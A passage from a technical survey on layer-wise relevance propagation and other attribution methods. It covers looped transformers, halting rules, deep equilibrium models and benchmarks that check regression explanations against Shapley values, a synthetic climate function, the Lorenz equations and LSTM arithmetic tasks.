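where $P$ stands for optional input layers, $F$ for the repeated block, $G$ for optional output layers and $N$ for the count. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, keep $N$ the same throughout training, while other researchers vary it so that users can choose it later. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained small looped transformers to follow chains of artificial facts. With more iterations, the networks could follow longer chains than any in their training data, but too many iterations made the predictions worse.

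*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles. The network solved 62.2% of the puzzles after 18 updates and 58.1% after 72. Any explanation of such a network should therefore state the number of updates.

Finally, a halting rule or a solver's tolerance can set the number of iterations separately for each input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) adds a halting unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after every iteration. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. *Universal Transformers* (2018) applies dynamic halting to each position in a sequence, so one word can go through more iterations than its neighbour. To unroll such a network, one copies the state of a finished position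 forward until the other positions finish. Each copy passes all the relevance it receives back to the state it was copied from.

A deep equilibrium model has no fixed number of layers at all. Bai, Kolter and Koltun, in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, define the network's final state as a fixed point, a state that another iteration leaves unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*, x).$$

A numerical solver searches for this state and stops when the difference between $f(z, x)$ and $z$ falls below a tolerance, or after a maximum number of steps. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) interprets this as an implicit halting rule. According to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), the number of iterations needed depends on the difficulty of the input and on how strongly $f$ contracts (how quickly it brings different states together).

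### One neuron at different counts

A network with a single neuron shows how much the count matters. Let

$$h(t) = 0.5\,h(t-1) + x, \qquad x = 1, \qquad h(0) = 4.$$

The network is linear, so LRP-0 assigns each term its contribution. After $N$ iterations, the starting state contributes $4 \times 0.5^N$ and the input contributes the rest.

| Iterations | Output | Relevance of $x$ | Relevance of the starting state | Starting state's share |
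|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 10 | 2.002 | 1.998 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| Limit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Suppose this network processes two inputs, both with $x = 1$, and stops after 3 iterations on the first and 10 on the second. The relevance of $x$ is 1.75 for the first input and almost 2 for the second. This difference comes entirely from the number of iterations, but a user who averaged relevances over many inputs, or ranked the inputs by them, would mistake it for a difference in how the network uses $x$.

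If the network starts from zero, the starting state receives no share and $x$ receives the whole output in both runs, but the outputs are then 1.75 and 1.998. Running both inputs for the same number of iterations makes the amounts comparable. If the network has a halting rule, however, at least one of the explanations then describes a computation that the network would not have performed. If neither remedy is suitable, it helps to report the starting state's share with every explanation.

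It also helps to number the iterations from the end, because the last iteration gives $x$ a relevance of 1 and the one before it gives 0.5, whatever the number of iterations. But the first iteration gives $x$ a relevance of 0.25 in the run of 3 and 0.002 in the run of 10.

A negative factor causes a different problem. Let $h(t) = -0.9\,h(t-1) + 1$, starting from zero. The state alternates between high and low values (1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18 and so on) and settles at about 0.53. The input's relevances, counted back from the last iteration, are 1, −0.9, 0.81 and so on. They add up to the output, but in a long run their absolute values add up to nearly 10, or 19 times the output.

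The ratio of the summed absolute relevances to the output is exactly 19 for an even number of iterations, while for an odd number it starts at 1 and rises slowly towards 19. It is therefore 19 after 10 iterations but 9.9 after 11. The absolute relevances hardly change between these two runs, adding up to 6.5 and 6.9, but the output doubles from 0.34 to 0.69. A heatmap that shows absolute relevances as fractions of the output would therefore change by a factor of about two, although the input and the weights are the same. Adding up an input's signed relevances over all iterations before taking absolute values solves this problem.

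Large looped models can behave in similar ways. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) collects reports of states that oscillate, circle or drift instead of settling. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that many looped models settle into a constant cycle through the layers of their block. If the cycle closes within one pass, every pass ends in the same state, which is a fixed point of the whole block. If the cycle takes several passes, the output depends on where in the cycle the run ends.

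Some differences between short and long runs are not artefacts. In *Attention Consistency Regularization for Interpretable Early-Exit Neural Networks*, Zhao (2026) notes that networks that can stop at an early layer may rely on different features there than at deeper layers. Zhao adds a training objective that aligns the attention maps of early exits with those of the final exit. This makes explanations easier to compare, but it changes the network, so it can't be used to examine one that is already trained.

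### Whether the starting state is the input

In the one-neuron example, relevance that reaches the starting state explains nothing about the input, much like the residue in the first column of the echo state network. In some looped transformers, however, the starting state is the input.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish two designs. A carry loop receives the prompt once, as its starting state, and each later iteration receives only the current state, so all relevance that reaches the starting state belongs to the prompt. A re-read loop starts from random noise and receives the prompt again at every iteration. The relevance that reaches its starting state therefore belongs to the noise, and a user has to add up the prompt's relevance over all iterations.

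Olszowiec and colleagues also added noise to the starting state to test how much it matters. Noise four times as large as the state reduced the output of every carry model to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large had little effect on the re-read models. This is consistent with the starting state's relevance fading in a re-read loop, although the test measured sensitivity, not relevance.

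### Why the network stopped

For input $x$, the network runs $N(x)$ iterations and computes $h_{N(x)}(x)$. Unrolling fixes the number of iterations at its value $N$ from that run, so LRP explains $h_N(x)$ as if $N$ had been set in advance. LRP therefore assigns no relevance to input features for their effect on when the network stops.

In an extreme case, the input only determines when the network stops. Suppose a network adds 1 to its state at every iteration and stops when the state reaches $x$. It outputs 7 for $x = 7$ and 12 for $x = 12$. The unrolled network is a sum of seven or twelve constants, so the biases receive all the relevance and $x$ none.

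A solver's tolerance has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose the network with the factor 0.5 and the starting state 4 stops once its state changes by less than 0.2. If $x$ is just below 1.2, the network stops after four iterations and outputs 2.5. If $x$ is just above 1.2, it stops after three and outputs 2.6. A tiny increase in $x$ therefore raises the output by 0.1 but lowers the relevance of $x$ from 2.25 to 2.1. Both explanations conserve relevance, but neither accounts for the jump.

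No published propagation rule appears to assign relevance to an input for its effect on the iteration count. The closest approach is DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025). It passes relevance back through the record of operations that automatic differentiation software keeps during a forward pass, so it adapts to the number of iterations that ran, and nobody has to unroll the network by hand. But the record omits the comparison that ended the loop, so DynamicLRP also leaves out the reason for stopping.

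A user could separately explain why the network stopped iterating. The halting unit's summed input at the last iteration is an ordinary output of the unrolled network, so LRP can start from it, with the value needed for stopping as the reference value. This second explanation would be on the scale of the halting score, and no rule converts it into the units of the main explanation, such as dollars or degrees.

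How much the omission matters depends on what the user wants to explain. In six of the eight language models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, 76–89% of the generated tokens (words or parts of words) ranked first after one iteration and stayed there, so stopping a little earlier or later would seldom have changed the text. But in most of these models, 73–88% of the total change in the output probabilities came after the top token was settled. Someone using a classifier may be able to ignore these later changes, but they matter to anyone who reads relevances as amounts.

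### Halting weights act as gates

Adaptive computation time does not simply use the last iteration's output. Graves averages the outputs of all iterations:

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\, y_n .$$

The weight $p_n$ is the halting unit's value at iteration $n$, except at the last iteration, where it is one minus the sum of the earlier weights. For example, halting values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 pass the threshold at the third iteration and give weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. If the three outputs are 10, 14 and 15, their weighted average is 3 + 7 + 3 = 13.

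Each term is the product of a halting weight and an output, so the weight is the gate and the output is the signal. The rule that assigns all relevance to the signal gives the three outputs relevances of 3, 7 and 3. The weights affect these amounts, but an input receives no relevance for shifting the weights, just as with the gates of an LSTM.

Giving the gates an equal share would not solve the problem. If all three outputs were 13, changing the halting weights would have no effect, because any average of 13s is 13, yet an equal split would still assign half the relevance to the weights. The derivative in Graves's paper describes their effect better. Raising the halting value of an earlier iteration moves weight to it from the last iteration, so the output changes in proportion to $y_n - y_N$. In the example, raising the first value from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the output by 0.5. This derivative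 also treats the number of iterations as constant, and Graves deliberately ignores the jumps that occur when that number changes.

The halting weights alone do not measure how important an iteration is. Graves describes a variant that penalised networks for their expected number of iterations. The networks learned to put nearly all the weight on the first iteration and to make the last iteration's output so large that it still dominated. For example, with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 and outputs of 1 and 500, the weighted outputs are 0.98 and 10.

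Newer networks place the weights differently, which changes what LRP leaves out:

- *AdaLoop* (2026) uses Graves's kind of average in an audio language model with at most eight iterations. Its halting unit receives the user's question as well as the current state, so that simple questions can take fewer passes. With the weights held constant, the question receives no relevance for this.
- *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) runs every iteration and averages the predictions. The count never changes, so only the gate problem remains.
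- Li and colleagues average inside the loop. Each new state is the old one plus a fraction $\gamma_t$ of the difference between the block's output and the old state. When $\gamma_t$ is near zero, almost all relevance passes straight back to the old state. The fraction fell in this way once the network had solved a puzzle, so relevance should skip the idle iterations and collect at earlier ones.

Other looped transformers use the output of a single iteration instead of an average. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) describes gates that estimate the probability of stopping at each iteration, given that the network has not stopped before. If the estimates for the first three iterations are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the probability of having stopped by each iteration is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.88, so a threshold of 0.8 ends the run after the third. The gate then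 selects which output to use but is not part of the formula for that output, and the unrolled network does not contain the gate.

Popescu and colleagues also found that simple stopping rules, such as a threshold on the model's confidence, often worked as well as a trained gate or better. With such a rule, the stopping signal comes from the prediction, so explaining the score also partly explains why the network stopped, but LRP still treats the threshold crossing as given.

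### The limit at a fixed point

For a deep equilibrium model, the solver's steps are a poor basis for an explanation because the solver may take shortcuts that do not correspond to layers, and two solvers can reach the same state by different paths. If the network is linear, unrolling is unnecessary. The following result is derived from the definition of LRP-0, not taken from a published study.

Let the state follow $z_t = W z_{t-1} + U x$, and let the output be $y = c^\top z_N$. In a network without biases, LRP-0 assigns each neuron its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it. The slopes at the last iteration are $c$, and each step back multiplies them by $W^\top$. Input feature $k$ enters at every iteration, so its total relevance is

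$$R_k = x_k \Big[\, U^\top \big( I + W^\top + (W^\top)^2 + \dots + (W^\top)^{N-1} \big)\, c \,\Big]_k .$$

The starting state receives the remainder, $z_0^\top (W^\top)^N c$. If all eigenvalues of $W$ are smaller than 1 in absolute value, this remainder vanishes as $N$ grows, and the sum in brackets converges to a matrix inverse:

$$R_k = x_k \Big[\, U^\top (I - W^\top)^{-1} c \,\Big]_k .$$

The fixed point is $z^* = (I - W)^{-1} U x$, so these relevances add up to the output $c^\top z^*$. With a single neuron and a factor of 0.5, the inverse is 2, which matches the last row of the table above.

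*On the Theory of Implicit Deep Learning* (2021) studies linear equilibrium models that always meet the condition, because they multiply the state by a matrix whose columns add up to one and by a factor below 1. Other networks can have a fixed point without meeting the condition. For example, $z = -2z + x$ has the solution $z = x/3$, but repeated iteration moves away from it, and the backward sum 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 … does not converge. The inverse still exists and gives $x$ a relevance of $x/3$, which is the whole output.

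Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021), in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, point out that stronger solvers can find such fixed points. To train these models, they solve the linear system

$$g = W^\top g + c$$

with $W$ replaced by the slopes of $f$ at the fixed point and $c$ by the slopes of the loss. In a linear network, $g$ is exactly the vector needed for the relevances. The same software can therefore compute them without storing any iterations, and the result does not depend on how the solver found the fixed point.

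The accuracy of the explanation depends on how close the solver came to a fixed point. If the final state differs from $Wz + Ux$ by a residual $e$, the relevances miss the output by $g^\top e$. For a single neuron with a residual of 0.01, the unexplained part of the output is 0.1 if the neuron's factor is 0.9, and 1 if the factor is 0.99. Bai and colleagues report that equilibrium models become harder to solve as training proceeds, sometimes needing more than three times as many steps. When they stopped one language model after 12 steps instead of 30, its perplexity, an error measure, rose from 24.0 to 29.2. An explanation that assumes a fixed point would not describe the output of that shortened run.

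With ReLUs and no biases, the formula still holds at the fixed point if one sets the rows of $W$ and $U$ for inactive neurons to zero. The formula is accurate for a long run once the set of active neurons has stopped changing. A bias, like the input, enters at every iteration and receives relevance each time. If the one-neuron network with the factor 0.5 also has a bias of 1, its output settles at 4, and the bias receives half of it.

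A nonlinear network can also have several fixed points, and the starting state may determine which one it reaches. Even then, the starting state receives no relevance in the limit if the backward sum converges. In a carry loop, the prompt is the starting state, so the biases would receive all the relevance. Applying LRP to a short run avoids the limit, but the prompt's relevance may already be shrinking for the same reason.

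Other propagation rules need their own conditions for convergence. At a fixed point, every backward pass splits relevance in the same proportions. The table shows these proportions for the neuron with a factor of −0.9 and an input of 1.

| Rule | Share to the input | Share to the previous state | Absolute relevances summed over iterations, relative to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 19 |
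| Gamma ($\gamma = 1$) | 1.31 | −0.31 | 1.9 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) | 2 | −1 | No limit |

With the last rule, the input's total relevance alternates between twice the output and zero with each added iteration, although the network has settled. The starting state's relevance makes up the difference, so each of these explanations conserves relevance. The other three rules assign the whole output to the input as relevance, as they must with only one input feature. With several features, each rule can divide the output differently. The epsilon rule also converges here, but its stabiliser absorbs part of the total relevance.

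### Attribution to inputs and attribution to iterations

A feature's contribution is the sum of its relevance over all iterations. We can also sum the relevance of all features that enter at one iteration, which shows how much of the output came in at that point. This second sum makes sense for a re-read loop, but in a carry loop nothing enters after the start. Without biases, the relevance in each layer of a carry loop sums to the full output, so it cannot be used to rank the iterations.

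Even where such a ranking exists, it describes one trained network, not the task. Graves trained networks to determine whether a list of numbers contained an odd number of ones. When the penalty for long computations was small, networks that solved the task used widely different numbers of iterations.

Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, attribute the influence of training examples to iterations. They start from TracIn, which estimates how much training on example $a$ changed the loss on test example $b$. TracIn multiplies the loss gradients of the two examples at several saved versions of the network and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate $\eta_k$.

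A looped transformer uses the same weights at every iteration, so the gradient with respect to these weights is a sum with one term per iteration. Let $\phi_t(b)$ be the term for iteration $t$. The influence on that iteration is

$$I_t(a, b) = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla \ell_k(a) \cdot \phi_{t,k}(b), \qquad \sum_t I_t(a, b) = \text{TracIn}(a, b).$$

The second equation resembles conservation in LRP, and in practice it held to within about $10^{-7}$. Full gradients would take too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress them during the backward pass. In a model with 135 million parameters and 32 iterations, compression changed the influences by about 4%.

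The researchers applied the method to three looped transformers. In one trained on the odd-or-even task, influence rose and fell every four iterations on an alternating test sequence, and the hidden state cycled through four clusters. A lookup table based on these clusters reproduced the correct answers for alternating sequences and was about 93% accurate on other sequences of length 40. The attribution led to a hypothesis that the researchers could check by other means.

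In a Sudoku network, influence remained high for more iterations on hard puzzles than on easy ones. Extra iterations also improved accuracy most on hard puzzles.

The third model was a chat model with 328 million parameters. On school mathematics problems, influence grew almost geometrically with each iteration, and the last one usually accounted for at least half of the total, whether the model ran for 2 iterations or 16. Kaissis and colleagues suggest that the model keeps an internal count of its iterations. The one-neuron example offers a simpler explanation, because the neuron produces a similar pattern without a counter. With a factor of 0.5, its last iteration supplies at least half of the input's relevance however many times it runs, and each earlier iteration supplies half as much as the next. Training may also have contributed, since it propagated gradients through only the last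 four iterations.

Step-resolved influence can show which training examples affected a late iteration, but not which features of the current input did. Like LRP, it also has difficulty when the number of iterations varies. Kaissis and colleagues warn that with adaptive halting or randomly chosen iteration counts, a given iteration number does not always mean the same thing for different examples.

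## Tests of regression explanations against known or computed answers

Researchers can check an explanation against an answer computed from the trained network with a slower method, usually the Shapley value, or against the known formula that generated the training data. These two answers can differ. Suppose every price in the training data is the sum $x_1 + x_2$ of two nearly equal inputs. A network that has learned $2x_1$ then predicts almost every price correctly. An explanation that assigns the whole price to $x_1$ agrees with the Shapley values of this network, but not with the formula.

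### Shapley values on five small datasets

Letzgus and colleagues tested retraining and restructuring, their two ways of giving LRP a reference value, on problems small enough to compute exact Shapley values. In three artificial datasets, the network had to learn the largest of eight numbers, a linear function in which only four of eight inputs matter, or Friedman's nonlinear test function. Of the other two datasets, one contains disease progression in 442 diabetes patients and the other contains 506 housing values from Boston. Each network had a single hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons and explained more than 90% of the variance in its target (R² > 0.9).

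The reference values lay a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from the output for an all-zero input to the highest output. Letzgus and colleagues measured explanations against the Shapley values of the clipped function $\max(0,\ f(x) - \tilde y)$. For comparison, they also corrected ordinary LRP explanations by shifting (subtracting an equal part of the reference value from every feature's relevance) and by scaling all relevances to the right total.

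The score is the mean squared difference between each explanation and the Shapley values, divided by the average difference for random explanations with the right total. A score of 0 means the explanation matches the Shapley values exactly, and a score of 1 means it is no better than random. Unlike pixel-flipping, this score depends on the amounts of relevance.

Restructuring reduced the error by more than 22% compared with scaling, and retraining reduced it by 17%. The errors are squared, so the reductions in dollars or degrees are only about 12% and 9%. Shifting did much worse, and its error on the largest-number task rose from 1.03 at the lowest reference value to 23 at the highest.

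The last three columns of the table give the error for retraining, followed by the error for restructuring.

| Dataset | Scaling, average | Low reference value | Middle reference value | High reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number | 0.277 | 0.276 / 0.297 | 0.204 / 0.210 | 0.202 / 0.198 |
| Linear | 0.405 | 0.318 / 0.355 | 0.245 / 0.267 | 0.421 / 0.375 |
| Friedman | 0.233 | 0.184 / 0.135 | 0.153 / 0.124 | 0.172 / 0.202 |
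| Diabetes | 0.336 | 0.321 / 0.312 | 0.284 / 0.278 | 0.238 / 0.249 |
| Boston | 0.523 | 0.355 / 0.278 | 0.332 / 0.266 | 0.824 / 0.615 |

Retraining had the lower error in six of the fifteen cases, and restructuring in the other nine. In all but one case, the difference was smaller than the two methods' error margins added together. The exception was the Boston data at the low reference value, where restructuring had the lower error. Boston also accounts for nearly all of restructuring's overall advantage, since both methods had an average error of 0.25 on the other four datasets. Restructuring needs no further training, which is a better reason to prefer it than its lower error.

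Because of the clipping, the tests cover only reference values between zero and the prediction. They therefore do not test explanations of, for example, why a flat costs less than usual, or the modified flooding formula that Letzgus and colleagues used for their age network. The networks also had only one hidden layer, so restructuring rewrote every hidden neuron, whereas in a deep network it leaves most layers unchanged.

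### What the Shapley value counts as a contribution

A low error in these tests means that the explanation agrees with one definition of a contribution. Suppose a price is the sum of two inputs, 900 and 300 dollars, and the reference value is 1,000 dollars. Neither input reaches 1,000 by itself, so the clipped function stays at zero until both are present. Whichever input is added second gets credit for all 200 dollars above the reference, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a Shapley value of 100 dollars.

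Integrated Gradients divides the same clipped function differently from the Shapley value. Along the straight line from zero to the actual input, the function rises only in the last sixth, where its slope is 1 for both inputs. The shares are therefore 150 and 50 dollars, the same as scaling gives. Scaling thus has no error here when measured against Integrated Gradients, but an error of 50 dollars for each input when measured against the Shapley value.

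Restructuring can produce either answer, even for two networks that compute the same price for all positive inputs. If a single hidden neuron adds up the inputs, flooding leaves an activation of 200 to explain, which splits into 150 and 50. If each input has its own hidden neuron, flooding caps both activations at 100, so each input receives 100.

The Shapley value gives the intended answer in the auction, but someone who considers 150 and 50 the natural division here would need a different standard of comparison. The scores may also not hold for other propagation rules, because the gamma rule with $\gamma = 2.5$ tends to bring LRP closer to the Shapley value.

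### Replacing features to test XpertAI

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for images, so Letzgus and colleagues tested XpertAI's range-by-range explanations by replacing an example's features one at a time with those of a real example whose output equalled the reference value. They did this once in descending and once in ascending order of relevance. A random order would, on average, move the output along a straight line between the predictions for the two examples. The score is the area between the measured curves and this line, and a larger area is better.

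Suppose an item costs 1,200 dollars and its replacement costs 1,000, with one feature responsible for 150 dollars of the difference and another for 50. Replacing the more important feature first lowers the price to 1,050, 50 below the line's value of 1,100. Replacing the other first lowers it to 1,150, 50 above the line. An explanation that assigns 150 and 50 gets the same full score as one that assigns 101 and 99, because the score depends only on how the explanation orders the features.

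The table shows how much XpertAI improved this score for LRP and for Integrated Gradients. Each test used three ranges and examples from the highest one.

| Dataset | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +50.7% | +7.2% |
| Wine ratings | +19.8% | +10.6% |
| Friedman | +12.6% | +1.9% |
| California housing | +2.5% | +9.7% |
| Diabetes | +3.8% | +4.4% |

Letzgus and colleagues argue that LRP gained more because it has no setting for a baseline input. Integrated Gradients already started from the average input, so it had less room to improve. This explanation fits the first three datasets, but Integrated Gradients gained more than LRP on the California and diabetes data.

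The percentages also don't show how far apart the methods were without XpertAI. In a separate comparison on the digits, XpertAI raised LRP's score from 0.40 to 0.56 with three ranges and from 0.49 to 0.78 with nine. In the same tests, it raised Integrated Gradients' score from 0.93 to 1.00 and from 1.32 to 1.36. XpertAI made LRP considerably better at ranking pixels, but Integrated Gradients ranked them better even without XpertAI.

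In another experiment on the digits, Letzgus and colleagues used six ranges and checked whether the explanations of the ranges were consistent with each other. They subtracted the relevance of the lower ranges from the ordinary explanation, which should leave only the relevance of the higher ranges. They then set pixels to zero in order of the remaining relevance. The output fell and levelled off close to the corresponding reference value, as expected if the remaining relevance identifies the pixels that raise the prediction above that value.

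A test on a wind turbine did check amounts. A turbine loses power when it does not face the wind directly, and Letzgus and colleagues added such losses to two years of measurements from a 2-megawatt turbine. They assigned random misalignments of up to 15 degrees and multiplied the recorded output by

$$\cos^3(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the angle of misalignment, whenever the wind was too weak for the turbine to run at full power. The formula implies a loss of about 10% at 15 degrees and 1% at 5 degrees. A small network learned to predict the output from the misalignment and the weather, with a typical error of just under 36 kilowatts.

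Ordinary LRP consistently overestimated the losses because its relevances included effects from other operating conditions. XpertAI with five ranges came much closer to the true losses on average. This result is encouraging for reading relevances in kilowatts, but it covers only one input feature. The smallest losses are also below the network's error. For instance, at an output of 1,000 kilowatts, a misalignment of 5 degrees causes a loss of only 11 kilowatts.

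### A climate function with known contributions

For the wind turbine, Letzgus and colleagues knew the contribution of one feature. Mamalakis and colleagues built an artificial climate problem in which they knew all of them. Its inputs are maps of sea surface temperature at 458 grid points, expressed as departures from the average. The output is a sum of separate functions, one for each grid point:

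$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}), \qquad C_i(0) = 0.$$

Each $C_i$ consists of straight segments that meet at five break points. The contribution of grid point $i$, relative to an average map, is $C_i(x_i)$. Applied to the function itself, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline, and occlusion (setting one input to zero and recording the change) all give exactly this amount, so the correct contribution does not depend on which of these definitions is used.

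Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million maps with the spatial correlations of real sea temperatures and trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of them. Its R² on the rest was slightly above 99%. They then correlated each explanation with the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for LRP-0, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion. It averaged close to zero for plain gradients, which measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

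Input×Gradient, and therefore LRP-0, would have missed the exact contributions even with a perfect network. Suppose $C_i$ rises with a slope of 1 up to $x_i = 1$ and with a slope of 3 after that. At $x_i = 2$ the contribution is 1 + 3 = 4, but Input×Gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes along the whole path and gives 4. Integrated Gradients also reached only about 0.8 on the trained network, so most of the shortfall probably comes from the network.

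That is plausible despite the high R², because neighbouring grid points usually warm and cool together, so the network can assign too much to one and too little to the next without much effect on its output. Individual predictions can also be quite inaccurate. For one map in the paper, the true output is 0.0660 and the network predicts 0.0802. Relevances that add up to this prediction must exceed the true contributions by 0.0142 in total, however good the explanation method is.

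A linear regression model, used for comparison, had an R² of 65%, and its explanations correlated with the ground truth at about 0.55. For a linear model, Input×Gradient gives each term's exact contribution relative to zero, so the low correlation is due to the model alone. The same method reached a correlation of about 0.8 on the neural network.

Mamalakis and colleagues recognise the problem and argue that the comparison is fair only if the network closely matches the true function, which is why they generated so many maps. They set the same condition for their later classification test with circular and square frames, where the network misclassified fewer than 1% of the test images. The climate results suggest that 99% is still not enough to treat every deviation as a fault of the explanation.

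The benchmark is more conclusive when methods give different results on the same network. For example, relevances from the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ correlated better with the absolute sizes of the contributions than with the positive contributions alone. This held throughout the 100,000 test maps, so the rule mixed up inputs that raise the output and inputs that lower it in more than a few examples.

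### Errors inserted into signals

Researchers can test an explanation if they know where the important features are, even without knowing their exact contributions. Millan and Achard (2020), in *Explaining Regression Based Neural Network Model*, generated ideal signals and inserted errors into copies of them. They trained a network to predict a signal's quality score, which was based on its distance from the ideal version. A good explanation of a predicted score should point to the times and dimensions where they inserted the errors.

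AGRA (short for "Accurate Gradient") is a new explanation method that uses several training runs to reduce noise. In a comparison of several methods, it located the times of the errors better than the existing ones.

This test is easy to understand and does not depend on the Shapley value or any other definition of a contribution. However, it does not check whether an explanation assigns the right amounts. If the score were a sum of squared errors, an error of 1 at one time and an error of 3 at another would contribute 1 and 9, but an explanation that assigned 5 to each would still find both. Using several training runs also changes what is being explained. Noise that differs between runs may be a nuisance to someone studying the signals, but part of it can reflect how one particular network works.

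### References from the Lorenz equations

The climate function has no interactions between inputs, which makes its contributions easy to define but is unrealistic for weather. Higgs and colleagues chose a system that does have them, the Lorenz-63 model of convection. Its three variables follow

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z .$$

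There is no single agreed way to divide a product such as $xy$ between its factors. For $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, Input×Gradient gives each factor the full product of 6, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, with a baseline of zero, give each factor 3. Higgs and colleagues therefore built a separate reference for each family of methods.

All three references come from the equations, not the network. Let $J_i$ be the derivative of a future value of the true system with respect to its starting value $s_i$, and let $s'$ be the baseline state.

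| Methods | Reference from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $J_i(s)$ |
| Input×Gradient and LRP | $s_i\, J_i(s)$ |
| Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value | $(s_i - s'_i)\displaystyle\int_0^1 J_i\big(s' + t(s - s')\big)\,dt$ |

Weather forecasters have long used $J_i$ to study how errors grow. The other two references are new. Each applies an existing explanation method's formula to the true slopes.

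The network had three hidden layers and predicted the state 0.25 time units ahead from the current state, with an R² of 0.9999. Higgs and colleagues used each method to attribute each of the three outputs to the three inputs at 500 states, which gave 4,500 values per method.

Input×Gradient correlated at 0.95 with LRP under the epsilon and gamma rules, but only at 0.68 with LRP under the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. For absolute values, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. Higgs and colleagues used the gamma or alpha-beta rule only in the second-to-last layer and the epsilon rule in all others, so using the alpha-beta rule in one layer was enough to change the explanation substantially. Because the gamma rule was also used in only one layer, its high correlation does not show that the explanation would stay close to Input×Gradient if the rule were used in every layer.

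The scores depended heavily on the choice of reference. Except for the alpha-beta rule, the absolute values correlated at 0.86–0.99 with the matching reference but at only 0.19–0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs agreed in 90–100% of cases with the matching reference and in only 65–76% with a mismatched one, where guessing would give about 50%. A researcher using only one of the references would have wrongly concluded that some of the methods had failed.

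The gradient method computes the network's slopes exactly, so any disagreement with $J_i$ is an error in what the network learned. The same is true of Input×Gradient and its reference. A high correlation between those two shows that the network's slopes are realistic, but it does not show that multiplying slopes by inputs is the right way to define a contribution. LRP's gamma and alpha-beta rules have no reference of their own, because they depend on the neurons of a particular network and the Lorenz equations contain no neurons.

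### Worse agreement where forecasts are better

The states of the Lorenz system trace out two lobes. Within a lobe, nearby starting states usually stay close together, but in the corridor between the lobes, a small difference can determine which lobe the system enters next. As expected, the network's forecasts were better in the lobes, but its explanations matched the equations more closely in the corridor.

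Higgs and colleagues measured this with the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretching of small differences, which is high in the corridor. As the ratio rose, six of the seven methods disagreed less with the matching reference, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. The forecast error rose with the ratio, but the rank correlation was only 0.23. The explanations could therefore be furthest from the physical reference where the forecasts were best.

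They interpret this to mean that a network can forecast well in a lobe without having learned the right slopes, because errors grow slowly there and many wrong slopes lead to nearly the same forecast. In the corridor, wrong slopes cause visible forecast errors, so training corrects them.

Part of the pattern may come from the measure of disagreement, which was one minus the cosine of the angle between the network's explanation and the reference. This measure reflects errors relative to the size of the slopes. If the network's slopes are off by 0.2 at right angles to the true ones, the disagreement is about 0.11 when the true slopes have a length of 0.4. It is about 0.001 when they have a length of 4, as they might where small differences grow quickly. Equal errors in the slopes would then produce much larger disagreement in the lobes.

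A forecast error gives little information about whether the slopes behind a single explanation are right. Comparing methods on the same network helps locate the fault. If LRP disagrees with the equations but matches Input×Gradient on the network, the propagation rule has added little error, and the disagreement probably comes from the network's slopes. If LRP also differs from Input×Gradient, as the alpha-beta rule did here, at least part of the disagreement comes from the rule.

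## Tests of explanations for recurrent networks

The climate and Lorenz tests used feed-forward networks, so they did not cover unrolling or gates. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019), Arras, Osman and colleagues tested explanations of an LSTM on simple arithmetic. The network read a sequence of numbers and had to add or subtract two of them, so the task was both a regression problem and a recurrent one.

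### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Each step of the sequence has two slots, one holding a number and the other holding zero. At two randomly chosen steps, $a$ and $b$, the number ($n_a$ or $n_b$) is in the first slot, and at all other steps it is in the second. The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$ and ignore the other numbers. For example, the sequence (0, 0.6), (0.9, 0), (0, 0.8), (0.7, 0) is a subtraction problem with the answer 0.2. A correct explanation assigns 0.9 to the second step, −0.7 to the fourth and zero to the others.

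The addition task used positive and negative numbers with absolute values between 0.5 and 1, while the subtraction task used only positive numbers. Each LSTM had one memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 steps, and tested the explanations on sequences of 13 or 14. The networks' typical error was below 0.01, so a bad explanation is unlikely to be the network's fault.

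They compared LRP under the four gate rules with Input×Gradient, occlusion (setting one step's input to zero) and contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's state into a part from a chosen word or phrase and a part from everything else.

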